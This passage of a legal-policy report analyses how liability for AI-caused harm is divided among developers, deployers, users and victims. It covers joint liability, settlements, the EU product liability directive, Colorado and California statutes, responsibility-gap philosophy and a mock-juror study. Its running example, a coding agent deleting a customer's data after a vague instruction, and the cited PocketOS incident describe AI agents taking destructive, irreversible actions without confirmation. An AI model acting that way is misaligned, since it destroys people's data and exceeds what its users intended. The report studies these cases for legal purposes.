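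When harm is indivisible, fault percentages divide responsibility for what the parties caused together, so a defendant could often have prevented harm attributed to the others. The deployer's share of the fault is 40%, but a proper backup would have prevented $80,000 of the $100,000 loss. This weakens an argument that some Minnesota legislators made when they restricted joint liability in 2003, that people should pay for the harm they cause but not for harm caused by others.

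That reply has limits, because the defendant might have been able to prevent only part of the harm. If only the deployer is insolvent, the developer ends up paying $66,700 and the user $33,300 under joint and several liability. Neither pays more than the loss its conduct added, which was $70,000 for the developer and $40,000 for the user. But if the developer is insolvent too, the user owes the full $100,000, including $60,000 that would have been lost even if the user had given a perfect instruction.

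A court that accepted the table of hypothetical losses could avoid this result. Joint and several liability applies to an indivisible injury, and the Restatement asks the factfinder to divide the damages by causation before assigning percentages. Of the $100,000 loss, the developer alone produced $10,000, and the developer and deployer together produced another $50,000. The user contributed only to the remaining $40,000, so the court could limit the user's joint liability to that amount. If the developer and deployer were insolvent, the customer would recover $40,000, compared with $100,000 under ordinary joint liability and $20,000 under several liability. This seems a better compromise than a threshold because it limits what a defendant pays to the harm it helped cause. However, it requires proof of the hypothetical losses, which would often be difficult to provide.

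The parties also differ in how well they can plan for insolvency. A developer can require its deployers to carry insurance, and a deployer can investigate the companies it buys from, but the customer may not even know that the developer exists. This is a reason to put the risk on the companies, but a weaker reason to put it on an individual user who has no more influence over the supply chain than the customer does. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues propose a narrow exception that would impose joint and several liability on anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, including such users.

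### Settlements and indemnities

Most lawsuits involve the possibility of settlement, and a settlement with one defendant can change what the others pay. Suppose the deployer settles with the customer early, and the developer and user remain jointly and severally liable. The court has to decide how much to deduct from the claim against them. It could deduct the amount that the deployer paid or the deployer's 40% share of the loss. If the developer and user are both solvent, the results in thousands of dollars are:

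| Deployer settles for | Court deducts | Developer pays | User pays | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The amount paid | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | The deployer's share | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| 50 | The amount paid | 33.3 | 16.7 | 100 |
| 50 | The deployer's share | 40 | 20 | 110 |

When a deployer settles, California courts deduct the amount it paid from the claim against the other defendants, who therefore bear the cost of a low settlement. They normally cannot recover that cost from the deployer, because a good-faith settlement protects it from claims for contribution. Louisiana courts instead deduct the settling party's percentage of fault, so the customer gains from a high settlement and loses from a low one. The EU's cartel directive likewise reduces the claim by the settling firm's relative responsibility, so a court may need to calculate that firm's share after it has left the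 case.

Deducting the amount paid gives the customer little reason to refuse a low offer, since the others will make up the difference if they can pay. Courts therefore look for collusion. In Florida, they consider the size of the settlement, the testimony of the settling parties and any evidence of bad faith. A credible estimate of the deployer's share would also help courts detect collusion. A payment of $10,000 looks suspicious if that share is $40,000, but reasonable if it might be $12,000.

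A defendant may instead settle the whole claim and ask the others to reimburse it. In Iowa, it can seek reimbursement only if the settlement also ended the customer's claims against the others. In New York, a defendant that settles gives up its right to contribution but keeps any right to indemnity.

Contribution divides a loss, whereas indemnity moves all of it to someone else. Sometimes the law requires this, as when the manufacturer of a defective product has to reimburse an innocent retailer. More often, the parties agree to it in a contract. If the deployer had promised to indemnify the developer against claims by customers, the developer could pay its $40,000 and then recover it from the deployer. The final division would be 0/80/20, whatever the jury thought of the developer's conduct. If the developer had instead promised to indemnify the deployer, it would be 80/0/20.

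Nguyen, Xu and colleagues treat the division between developer and deployer as mainly a matter for contracts, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate over the risk. This is plausible for two large companies, but a small deployer that accepts a developer's standard terms may have had no chance to negotiate. Its promise to indemnify the developer reflects their relative bargaining power more than their responsibility for the harm.

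An indemnity between the companies also does not bind the customer, who can still sue the developer. The developer then depends on the deployer's ability to reimburse it. If the deployer is insolvent, the developer bears $40,000 under several liability and $66,700 under joint and several liability with proportional reallocation, the same as without the indemnity.

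## Statutes that assign liability along the AI supply chain

Most of the liability rules described so far predate modern AI, and courts have to fit AI systems into them. Some legislatures have now passed statutes with AI in mind. The broadest, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes companies strictly liable for harm from defective products. It covers products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive.

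### Who counts as a manufacturer

The 1985 directive left the meaning of "product" uncertain for new technologies. The new one expressly includes software. The European Union adds in the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) that cloud software counts too, and that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. But information is not a product, so an e-book with dangerous advice falls outside the directive. It isn't obvious whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is information or a software malfunction.

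In the deleted-data example, the deployer is the manufacturer of the product because it sells the coding tool, and the developer's model is a component. Under Article 8, the deployer is liable for defects in the whole product, including any component it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. The developer is also liable if its model made the product defective. The user is not liable under the directive, but the customer could still sue the user for negligence under national law.

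A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The developer could cite the missing backups, but this defence would probably fail because the deletion fault was in the agent itself.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for software they can still update. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from its own update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that introduces a deletion fault in a later version of its model therefore can't defend itself by showing that the first version didn't have the fault.

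Agents complicate control because they use other companies' tools. A manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. But when a court decides whether a product is defective, it must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A coding tool could therefore be defective because it cannot safely handle a storage service that deletes volumes without confirmation, as in the PocketOS incident, even if the tool's maker had no dealings with that service.

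A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. If product-safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the change must affect the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. A firm that retrains a customer-service model to give medical advice would probably meet both conditions. The firm can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not affect, but this may be very hard with a neural network, because retraining for one task can change behaviour on others.

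Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. If a company then builds it into a commercial product, that company, not the original makers, is liable for the software's defects. Courts may have to decide whether this exemption covers a model that a company gives away to attract customers.

### What the customer has to prove

The customer must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, but not merely because a better product exists. A warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the developer in the example couldn't avoid liability just by warning deployers about the fault.

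Under Article 9, if the customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

Article 10 then provides several presumptions, all of which the company can rebut:

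| What the customer shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
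| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

An agent that erases a live data set when told to "clean up" looks like an obvious malfunction, and lost data is the typical result of a deletion fault. The customer might therefore win without an expert rerunning the agent.

These presumptions don't help to divide the loss. A court that presumes both a defect and a causal link still doesn't know what a repaired agent would have done, and the developer's Shapley share varied between 20% and 50% depending on that fact. This uncertainty need not delay the customer's compensation, but it remains when the companies divide the loss among themselves, which the directive leaves to national law.

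### Who pays under the directive

If the developer and deployer are both liable, Article 12 makes their liability joint and several, and under Article 13 a third party's conduct does not reduce what they owe. The user's vague instruction therefore does not affect the customer's claim. But if the customer had typed the instruction, the court could reduce the award for the customer's fault. This will matter a great deal for consumer products, where the user and the victim are often the same person.

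The table shows how much of the $100,000 each party would finally bear, in thousands of dollars. It assumes that the customer collects from the deployer and that national law divides the cost 40/40/20 where it can.

| Situation | Developer | Deployer | User | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer can recover from both of the others | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| The deployer has no claim against the user | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
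| The developer is a small firm and the deployer has waived its claim against it | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| The customer typed the instruction and the court deducts 20% | 40 | 40 | – | 20 |

The third row reflects a special rule for small software suppliers. A manufacturer that builds a supplier's software into its product cannot recover compensation from the supplier if it waived that right by contract. The supplier must have been a small enterprise when it marketed the component, which in EU law means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The waiver binds only the manufacturer, and no contract can limit what either company owes the customer.

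If all the liable companies are insolvent, joint liability doesn't help victims. Article 8 allows member states to compensate these victims through special schemes, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.

### The harms and victims left out

Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, so PocketOS would have no claim for its deleted database. People can't claim for data they use professionally, even if they also use it privately. The customer in the example could therefore recover only if they were an individual whose data had no professional use. Data that the customer can restore from a backup at no cost doesn't automatically count as a loss.

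Purely financial harm, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive. An applicant rejected because of a biased hiring system would have to rely on other laws.

The European Commission had proposed a second statute, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have applied to fault-based claims, so it could have helped some of these victims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims over AI therefore still depend mainly on each country's law.

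### Colorado's relative-fault rule

Colorado has legislated on algorithmic discrimination, one of the harms that the EU directive omits. The state's 2024 AI act included a duty of reasonable care to protect consumers from it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces that act and drops the duty, as the law firm Krieg DeVault explains. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

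The liability rule applies only to lawsuits under state anti-discrimination law in which an automated tool materially influenced a decision about someone's education, job, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. It creates no new right to sue and does not address deleted data.

In these lawsuits, the court must assign developers and deployers their relative shares of the fault. Colorado defines both terms differently from how this report has used them so far. A "deployer" is the business that makes the decision, such as an employer, and "developer" includes the vendor that sells the hiring tool. The company that trained the underlying model can also count as a developer, unless the vendor built the model into the tool without that company's knowledge.

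Suppose a hiring tool unlawfully screens out older applicants, and a court awards one of them $100,000. If the vendor is 60% at fault and the employer 40%, the vendor owes $60,000 and the employer owes $40,000. The law does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law permits. It also gives the companies no new way to assign fault to the applicant.

The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way that the vendor intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the employer used an interview-scheduling tool to rank candidates, the vendor would owe nothing under this rule, and the employer would presumably owe the full $100,000. Vendors therefore have a reason to define the intended use narrowly. But only one of these conditions has to be met, so a vendor that excludes ranking in its documentation could still be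 liable if it advertises the tool for ranking.

The law also restricts contracts. If the employer had promised to indemnify the vendor, the vendor could normally have passed its $60,000 to the employer. Colorado voids such a promise to the extent that it covers a party's liability for its own acts or omissions in these discrimination cases. It makes an exception for a developer that gave the required documentation and whose customer used the tool in an unintended way. Other commercial terms remain enforceable, and companies can still buy insurance. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, would leave the split between developers and deployers mainly to negotiation.

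The law doesn't define relative fault, so courts still have to choose a baseline for judging it. When a tool has discriminatory effects that nobody intended, the court must decide what a careful vendor would have done. The law's documentation rules offer one possible answer, since they require developers to tell deployers about known limitations and harmful uses. If a court decided that due care required only this disclosure, it would compare the vendor with one that issued a warning, not one that repaired the tool. In the deleted-data example, switching from a repair baseline to a warning baseline cut the developer's share from 40% to 6.7%. The law also gives some support to a stricter baseline, because complying with it does not excuse a breach of any other law.

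### Ruling out the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the deleted-data case, neither company could defend itself against the customer by arguing that the agent deleted the files on its own.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable, so the customer must still prove negligence or some other ground for the claim. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The developer could therefore blame the deployer for the missing backup, but it could not use the agent's independence as a defence in itself. Colorado's law similarly provides that using an automated tool for a decision does not excuse discrimination.

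In California, the parties to a lawsuit can therefore still dispute whether a company's safeguards were adequate, as they do in the state's own suit against OpenAI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions that suit as a test of the question.

### Naming the responsible party in advance

British law identifies a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle before any accident. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation system, which Reed and colleagues compare to a driving test for the vehicle. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle can drive with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator also has responsibilities.

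The "user-in-charge" is a person who sits ready to take over. While the vehicle is driving itself, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The immunity ends if the vehicle signals them to take control and they don't do so in time. They also keep other duties, such as having insurance. The immunity addresses part of the problem in the Herzberg case, where the safety driver alone bore criminal liability. But it would not have applied to Uber's car, which was a test vehicle, because it covers only vehicles that the government has authorised.

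Responsibility to a regulator is separate from the duty to compensate the victim, which falls first on the vehicle's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays even if nobody proves that the driver or the software company was careless. The insurer can then seek reimbursement from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. The victim's own negligence can reduce the payment.

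The 2024 Act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is a baseline for approving vehicles, but a court could also use it to ask what a careful driver would have done in the same situation. The government plans to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

This arrangement would be hard to copy for coding agents. Reed and colleagues point out that such certification schemes are specific to one activity, so it is difficult to generalise from them. A regulator can test a car on roads, and the authorised company can test its software and hardware together, but nobody certifies a coding agent together with every deployer's storage system and every instruction a user might type.

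### Proposals in Congress

Two bills in the US Senate would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for harm caused by defective ones. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical information about those systems. The professionals would remain responsible for their own work.

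In autumn 2026, several senators from both parties pressed to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, partly in response to cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. If both groups were liable, damages would still have to be divided between them, and state law will largely continue to govern that division unless Congress sets a rule.

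### What each rule requires a court to find

These statutes differ in how much a court has to know before the victim receives any money:

| Rule | Needed to pay the victim | Needed only to divide the cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Named payer (British vehicle insurance) | The vehicle was driving itself and caused the accident | Whether someone else is liable and must reimburse the insurer |
| Joint liability (EU directive) | A company's product was defective and caused the damage | Each company's share under national law |
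| Relative fault (Colorado) | Each defendant is liable, and its share of the fault | Usually nothing |

A statute that names who pays requires the least evidence, but the legislature has to choose the right party. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the entire regulatory burden on one party in an AI supply chain makes that party responsible for things it neither knows about nor controls. An insurer can accept this because it charges for the risk, but a small deployer that bought a model from a large developer may be unable to do so. Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for deployers as an open legal question, and warn that businesses may avoid AI agents if they cannot manage the liability or insure against it.

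Colorado's rule requires the most fact-finding. If existing law provides no joint liability, the applicant in the hiring case cannot collect from either company until the court has compared their conduct. Much of the evidence will be in the vendor's records, which the applicant has never seen. The law requires developers and deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years, including version identifiers and notices of updates where relevant. These records may help reconstruct what happened, but they don't show what a less biased version of the tool would have decided.

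Joint liability seems the best of the three for a case like the deleted data. No legislature could have known in advance whether the developer, the deployer or the user would contribute most, and under joint liability the customer doesn't have to prove who did. The case for it is weaker if a company that contributed little would have to prove its share against much larger opponents.

### Putting the burden of proof on the contributors

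*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes an alternative based on Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic waste sites. Hilbert would divide liability according to how far each party's intentions shaped the harmful output, from the choice of training objective to the user's prompt. The more specifically a party intended the output, and the more foreseeable the harm, the greater its responsibility. This may rank the parties plausibly, but it doesn't determine what percentage of the liability each should bear.

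The more practical part of the proposal concerns who must supply the missing evidence. Hilbert describes Superfund as making each contributor liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. Courts apply the law more harshly, and each contributor can owe the whole cost if the contamination is indivisible. To pay less, a contributor must prove that there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

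The Supreme Court accepted a fairly rough division of liability in *Burlington Northern* (2009). Two railways owned part of a polluted site in California. The trial judge multiplied their portion of the land (19%), the portion of time the polluter had leased it (45%) and the portion of the contamination from the relevant chemicals (66%). This gave about 6%, which the judge increased by half to allow for error, so the railways owed 9%. An AI supply chain has no obvious equivalent of land area and lease time, but the case shows that a court might accept an approximate calculation if the evidence supports it.

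In the deleted-data case, it matters exactly who bears the burden of proof. If the agent had been repaired but the instruction was still vague and there was still no backup, the loss could have been from zero to $90,000. A court that resolves this uncertainty against each party separately would assign each its highest possible share, which is 50% for the developer, 50% for the deployer and 30% for the user, or 130% in total. The customer would still collect only $100,000, so the court would have to decide how to reduce the shares to 100%.

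A better rule would put the burden of proving each missing entry on the party best able to supply it. Only the developer can readily build the repaired agent. If it doesn't, the court could assume that a repaired agent would have deleted nothing important, which gives shares of 50/35/15. The developer could lower its share by building the repaired agent and showing that it also misread "clean up". The deployer would have to prove what its backups would have saved. The rule would give each company a reason to produce evidence instead of withholding it.

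Without this refinement, the proposal could be unfair to users. To prove that a clear instruction would have saved only $40,000 worth of data, the user would need access to the developer's model and the deployer's storage settings. An individual, unlike a large company, could not run the necessary tests. Superfund eases a similar problem by letting the government settle early with minor contributors, and an AI law could exempt individuals from the burden of proof.

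Hilbert also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for opaque models. If a system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the company would have to prove that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is easier on victims than the EU directive, which requires more than that before a court presumes a defect. The presumption could apply to some good products, since any widely used model will sometimes cause a foreseeable kind of harm.

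Legislators could also compensate victims without dividing responsibility for each incident. Hilbert cites the American vaccine fund, which gets its money from an excise tax on every dose. Roughly 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund could pay the customer without anyone calculating what a repaired agent would have done. The government would still have to decide how much each company pays. A tax on use would charge careful and careless developers the same rate unless the rate depended on their safety records.

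## The model as a blamed party, and where its share goes

No statute described so far lets a court order a model to pay. Yet many people who hear that a coding agent deleted a customer's data blame the agent as well as the companies. If the shares must add up to the whole loss, someone else has to bear the part these people assign to the model. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about who that should be, partly because they disagree about what kind of thing a model is.

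### A product or an employee

On the simplest view, the model is a product, and a court only has to ask what the people who made, sold and used it did wrong. Hilbert defends this view by comparing a model to a die. The maker of a fair die chooses which rolls are possible and how likely each one is, though not any particular roll. A developer likewise chooses the training objective and the data, which shape what the model may do. If a rare run of rolls would cause damage, a clear warning might shift responsibility to the person who throws the die.

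There is also an economic argument. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola*, a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. Nguyen and colleagues think this applies to most companies that train and deploy AI.

But calling the model a product doesn't guarantee that anyone pays for the harm. If liability depends on fault, a careful developer owes nothing for a flaw that no reasonable test would have found. In England, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. Even under strict liability, the customer has to show a defect, and one wrongly deleted file may not be enough, because the most reliable agent on the market will still occasionally make that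 mistake.

A second view treats the model like an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's careless work even if the employer took every precaution. Under the Restatement, the employer is liable for the employee's entire share of the fault, whether or not the state has joint and several liability. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

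The argument for extending this rule to AI is that a company shouldn't escape liability by giving a person's job to an agent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if it could, it would have an extra reason to lay people off.

Vicarious liability passes on a liability that someone else already has, and a model has none. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) explain in *New tech old law part 2* that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce therefore concludes that an organisation generally can't be vicariously liable for an AI tool. It can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the tool carelessly. In rare cases it also has a "non-delegable" duty, which it keeps even when it gives the work to somebody else. For example, if an NHS Trust buys a diagnostic tool and a defect in it harms a patient, the Trust would have to compensate the patient itself and then seek a contribution from the developer.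 This gives the patient much the same protection as vicarious liability would, but such duties arise mainly in places like prisons, care homes and schools, so the seller of a coding tool probably has none.

It is also unclear who would count as the model's employer. Hilbert finds that the law of employers and agents fits the deployer well but may not cover the developer, whose training gave the agent its tendencies. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises a similar problem about automated cars, which often come from networks of firms with no clear hierarchy. A developer could compare itself to a university, which isn't expected to pay for its graduates' mistakes at work, but the comparison is generous to the developer because, unlike a university, it can sell identical copies of one model to thousands of deployers.

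### The responsibility gap

A third view is that sometimes nobody is responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by stating what the machine will do. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual says, the manufacturer is responsible. Otherwise, the operator is.

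A machine that keeps learning while it works upsets this arrangement, because it changes its own rules. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would learn from that building. Better engineering can't remove such errors entirely, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Society must either give up these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

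Language models mostly learn before release, so a developer can test the version it sells. But their behaviour is still hard to predict, and the argument doesn't depend on when they learned.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) rejects the principle about control. In its main example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but is still responsible because they knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a company that releases an agent knowing it sometimes deletes files doesn't need to know which files it will delete, or when, to be responsible for the loss. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. It is the main point when dividing a loss, because a developer's share depends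 on its decision to release the agent.

The chapter is less convincing about whom to blame. It considers the user the most obvious culprit, such as the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the occupant of a self-driving car. But in the deleted-data example, the developer knew about the fault and the user may not have. The chapter's own conditions for blame, knowing the risk and freely choosing to take it, point to the developer.

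According to the chapter, a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm, but this would probably not be a moral disaster. Engineers can often prevent a repeat without punishing anyone, and a society can honour a victim in other ways, such as a funeral. Neither helps the customer recover $100,000, which would have to come from an insurer or a strictly liable company.

Other philosophers think "gap" is the wrong description. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to group responsibility. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If so, the task is to divide responsibility among many candidates, as the Shapley value does. For cases where nobody seems responsible, *Closing the Responsibility Gap* suggests a tie-breaker based on who had control beforehand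 and who expected to benefit. This favours assigning responsibility to the developer and deployer, who earn money from the agent, although the user also benefits from its work.

### Giving the model a share of its own

The philosophers Floridi and Sanders would count some software as a moral agent. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* summarises their conditions. The software must interact with its environment, change state by itself, be able to change the rules it follows, and be capable of causing moral good or evil. This view is attractive because it allows responsibility to be spread across people and machines, without anyone having to trace every action to a particular person.

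The conditions seem too easy to satisfy. A thermostat that learns a household's habits interacts with its surroundings, acts unprompted and revises its own rules, and it could harm an elderly resident by letting the house get too cold. *Moral zombies* denies that algorithms are moral agents, drawing on the philosopher Gary Watson's view that a moral agent must govern itself and be answerable to others. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that blame is pointless unless it can affect its target, but leaves open whether a future machine might meet that condition.

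Legal personhood doesn't require the ability to feel, since companies are legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. The best argument for this is that a victim would have an obvious defendant and wouldn't need to work out which company had been careless.

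But the model would have no money to pay damages unless the law required someone to provide it. If a court assigned 25% of the customer's loss to a model with no assets, the customer would not recover $25,000 under several liability. If the developer had to pay into a fund for its model, the developer would bear the cost, and the law could have made it pay directly. The main difference is that the fund might cap the developer's loss, just as shareholders can lose only what they invested. Personhood could therefore protect developers more than victims. Hilbert thinks the law doesn't need it, because every current system results from human decisions that a court can trace. The UK statement also assumes that AI systems have no legal personality, according to Freshfields.

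### The mock-juror study

Courts don't list the AI system on a verdict form, so real trials can't show how much blame jurors would have given it or who received that blame instead. Nguyen and colleagues studied this with 199 Americans recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, in which an unintended harm cost the victim $100,000. The last column shows how often participants gave the AI system some of the fault:

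| Case | What happened | Blamed the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice and posted the recordings, and a scammer used one to trick her family into paying a ransom | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor and followed a friend's suggestion to fast as well | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
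| Data loss | An agent told to fix a restaurant's slow website deleted a neighbour's files from a shared server | 37.1% |

The participants first learned a simplified test for negligence, covering carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. They then divided the fault three times. The first time, they could assign it to the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The second time, the researchers told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could bear no fault, so they divided all the fault among the other three. The third time, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the results as they typed.

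In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. Belief that the AI was conscious doesn't seem to explain this. Two-thirds rated everyday AI systems at zero for feeling pain and pleasure, and how they rated AI's capacity for feeling, or for planning and self-control, barely predicted how much they blamed it. One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35% but noted that it could do only what the deployer's settings allowed.

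The 36% might be lower in a courtroom. The form offered the AI system as one of four answers, and some participants may not have thought to blame it if it hadn't been listed. They also answered alone, whereas jurors discuss a case before they decide.

Three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript in exactly the same way at first, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. They then did different things with the 15%. The last two columns show how much of the $100,000 the victim could collect, in thousands of dollars, if the user had no money:

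| What happened to the 15% | Victim | Deployer | User | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer absorbed it | 10 | 55 | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| All three absorbed it in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | 47 | 88 |
| The victim and user absorbed it, and more | 25 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 75 |

The third participant assigned the deployer less fault once the AI system was off the list.

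Nguyen and colleagues call such shifts towards the victim or user "blame leakage". Of the 97 answers that blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) later gave the victim, the user or both a noticeably larger share. This measure counts any result other than the first row as leakage, even if the answer only scales up everyone's share. By the standard of the second row, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%), excluding two that had blamed the AI system for everything.

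The 73% figure assumes that the deployer should absorb the model's whole share, a view the researchers use as a reference point but don't fully endorse. When American law reallocates the share of a defendant who can't pay, it does so much more often in proportion to fault than in equal parts. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, for example, a California court raised two solvent defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. A juror who answers 12/47/41 has reallocated the AI system's share in the same way.

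The 27% is therefore better evidence that something went wrong, but no group divided the fault a second time with the AI system still on the list, so the study can't show how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Poor memory is unlikely to explain the changes, because the researchers reminded participants of their earlier answers.

Participants also weren't told where the AI system's share should go. A judge could tell jurors to treat whatever the agent did as the deployer's conduct, or could let them assign the agent a share and then add it to the deployer's, as in *Spencer*. For the leaked manuscript, the second method would add the agent's 15% to the deployer's share, for a total of 55%, even if the jurors themselves would have divided that 15% differently.

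Deciding whether the model's share should go to the developer or the deployer is harder, and the study doesn't help with this because one company both developed and deployed the system in all four cases. When the developer and deployer are different companies, jurors might assign the model's share to the one that trained it, the one whose name is on the product, or neither.

### How this compares with other experiments

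Long before chatbots, people tended to blame the human nearest to an automated system when it failed. Researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", a term that came up in the Herzberg case. The operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash and protects the people inside.

The mock jurors partly fit this pattern. The user's share rose noticeably in 48 of the 97 answers, but the victim's share rose in 40, and a victim isn't usually an operator. The risk is greater for victims because they can, at least in principle, collect damages for the user's extra share from the user, while any extra share assigned to the victim reduces the award.

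Nguyen and colleagues also review other experiments, with mixed results on how harshly people judge machines. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and a machine drove a car together and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. Franklin and colleagues (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. In a study by Stuart and Kneer (2021), people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot about equally. Shank and DeSanti (2018) found that people who learned of a moral violation judged the AI's behaviour more wrong, but didn't judge the organisation, programmers or users more harshly.

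These results may be compatible, since the experiments used different situations and asked about different things. They are a poor basis for a general rule that an AI system deserves, say, 15% of the fault. Lima and colleagues (2023) asked the question closest to compensation. Their participants held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more.

The mock-juror study also suggests that people's ranking of the parties by fault is more reliable than the exact percentages they assign. Participants said whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. Where two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more failings received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when participants gave identical answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within ten percentage points only 37% of the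 time. This doesn't prove that the jurors were inconsistent, because yes-or-no answers can hide differences in how careless two parties were. Still, a difference of one percentage point is often decisive in law.

### Did the jurors adjust their answers to help the victim?

In the third phase, two-thirds of participants learned a rule under which a small change in the percentages could greatly change what the victim received. The researchers expected some to adjust their findings in the victim's favour. The four rules raised the proportion of favourable findings by between 0.6 and 6.8 percentage points, but none of the individual effects was statistically significant. The pooled effect was 3.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

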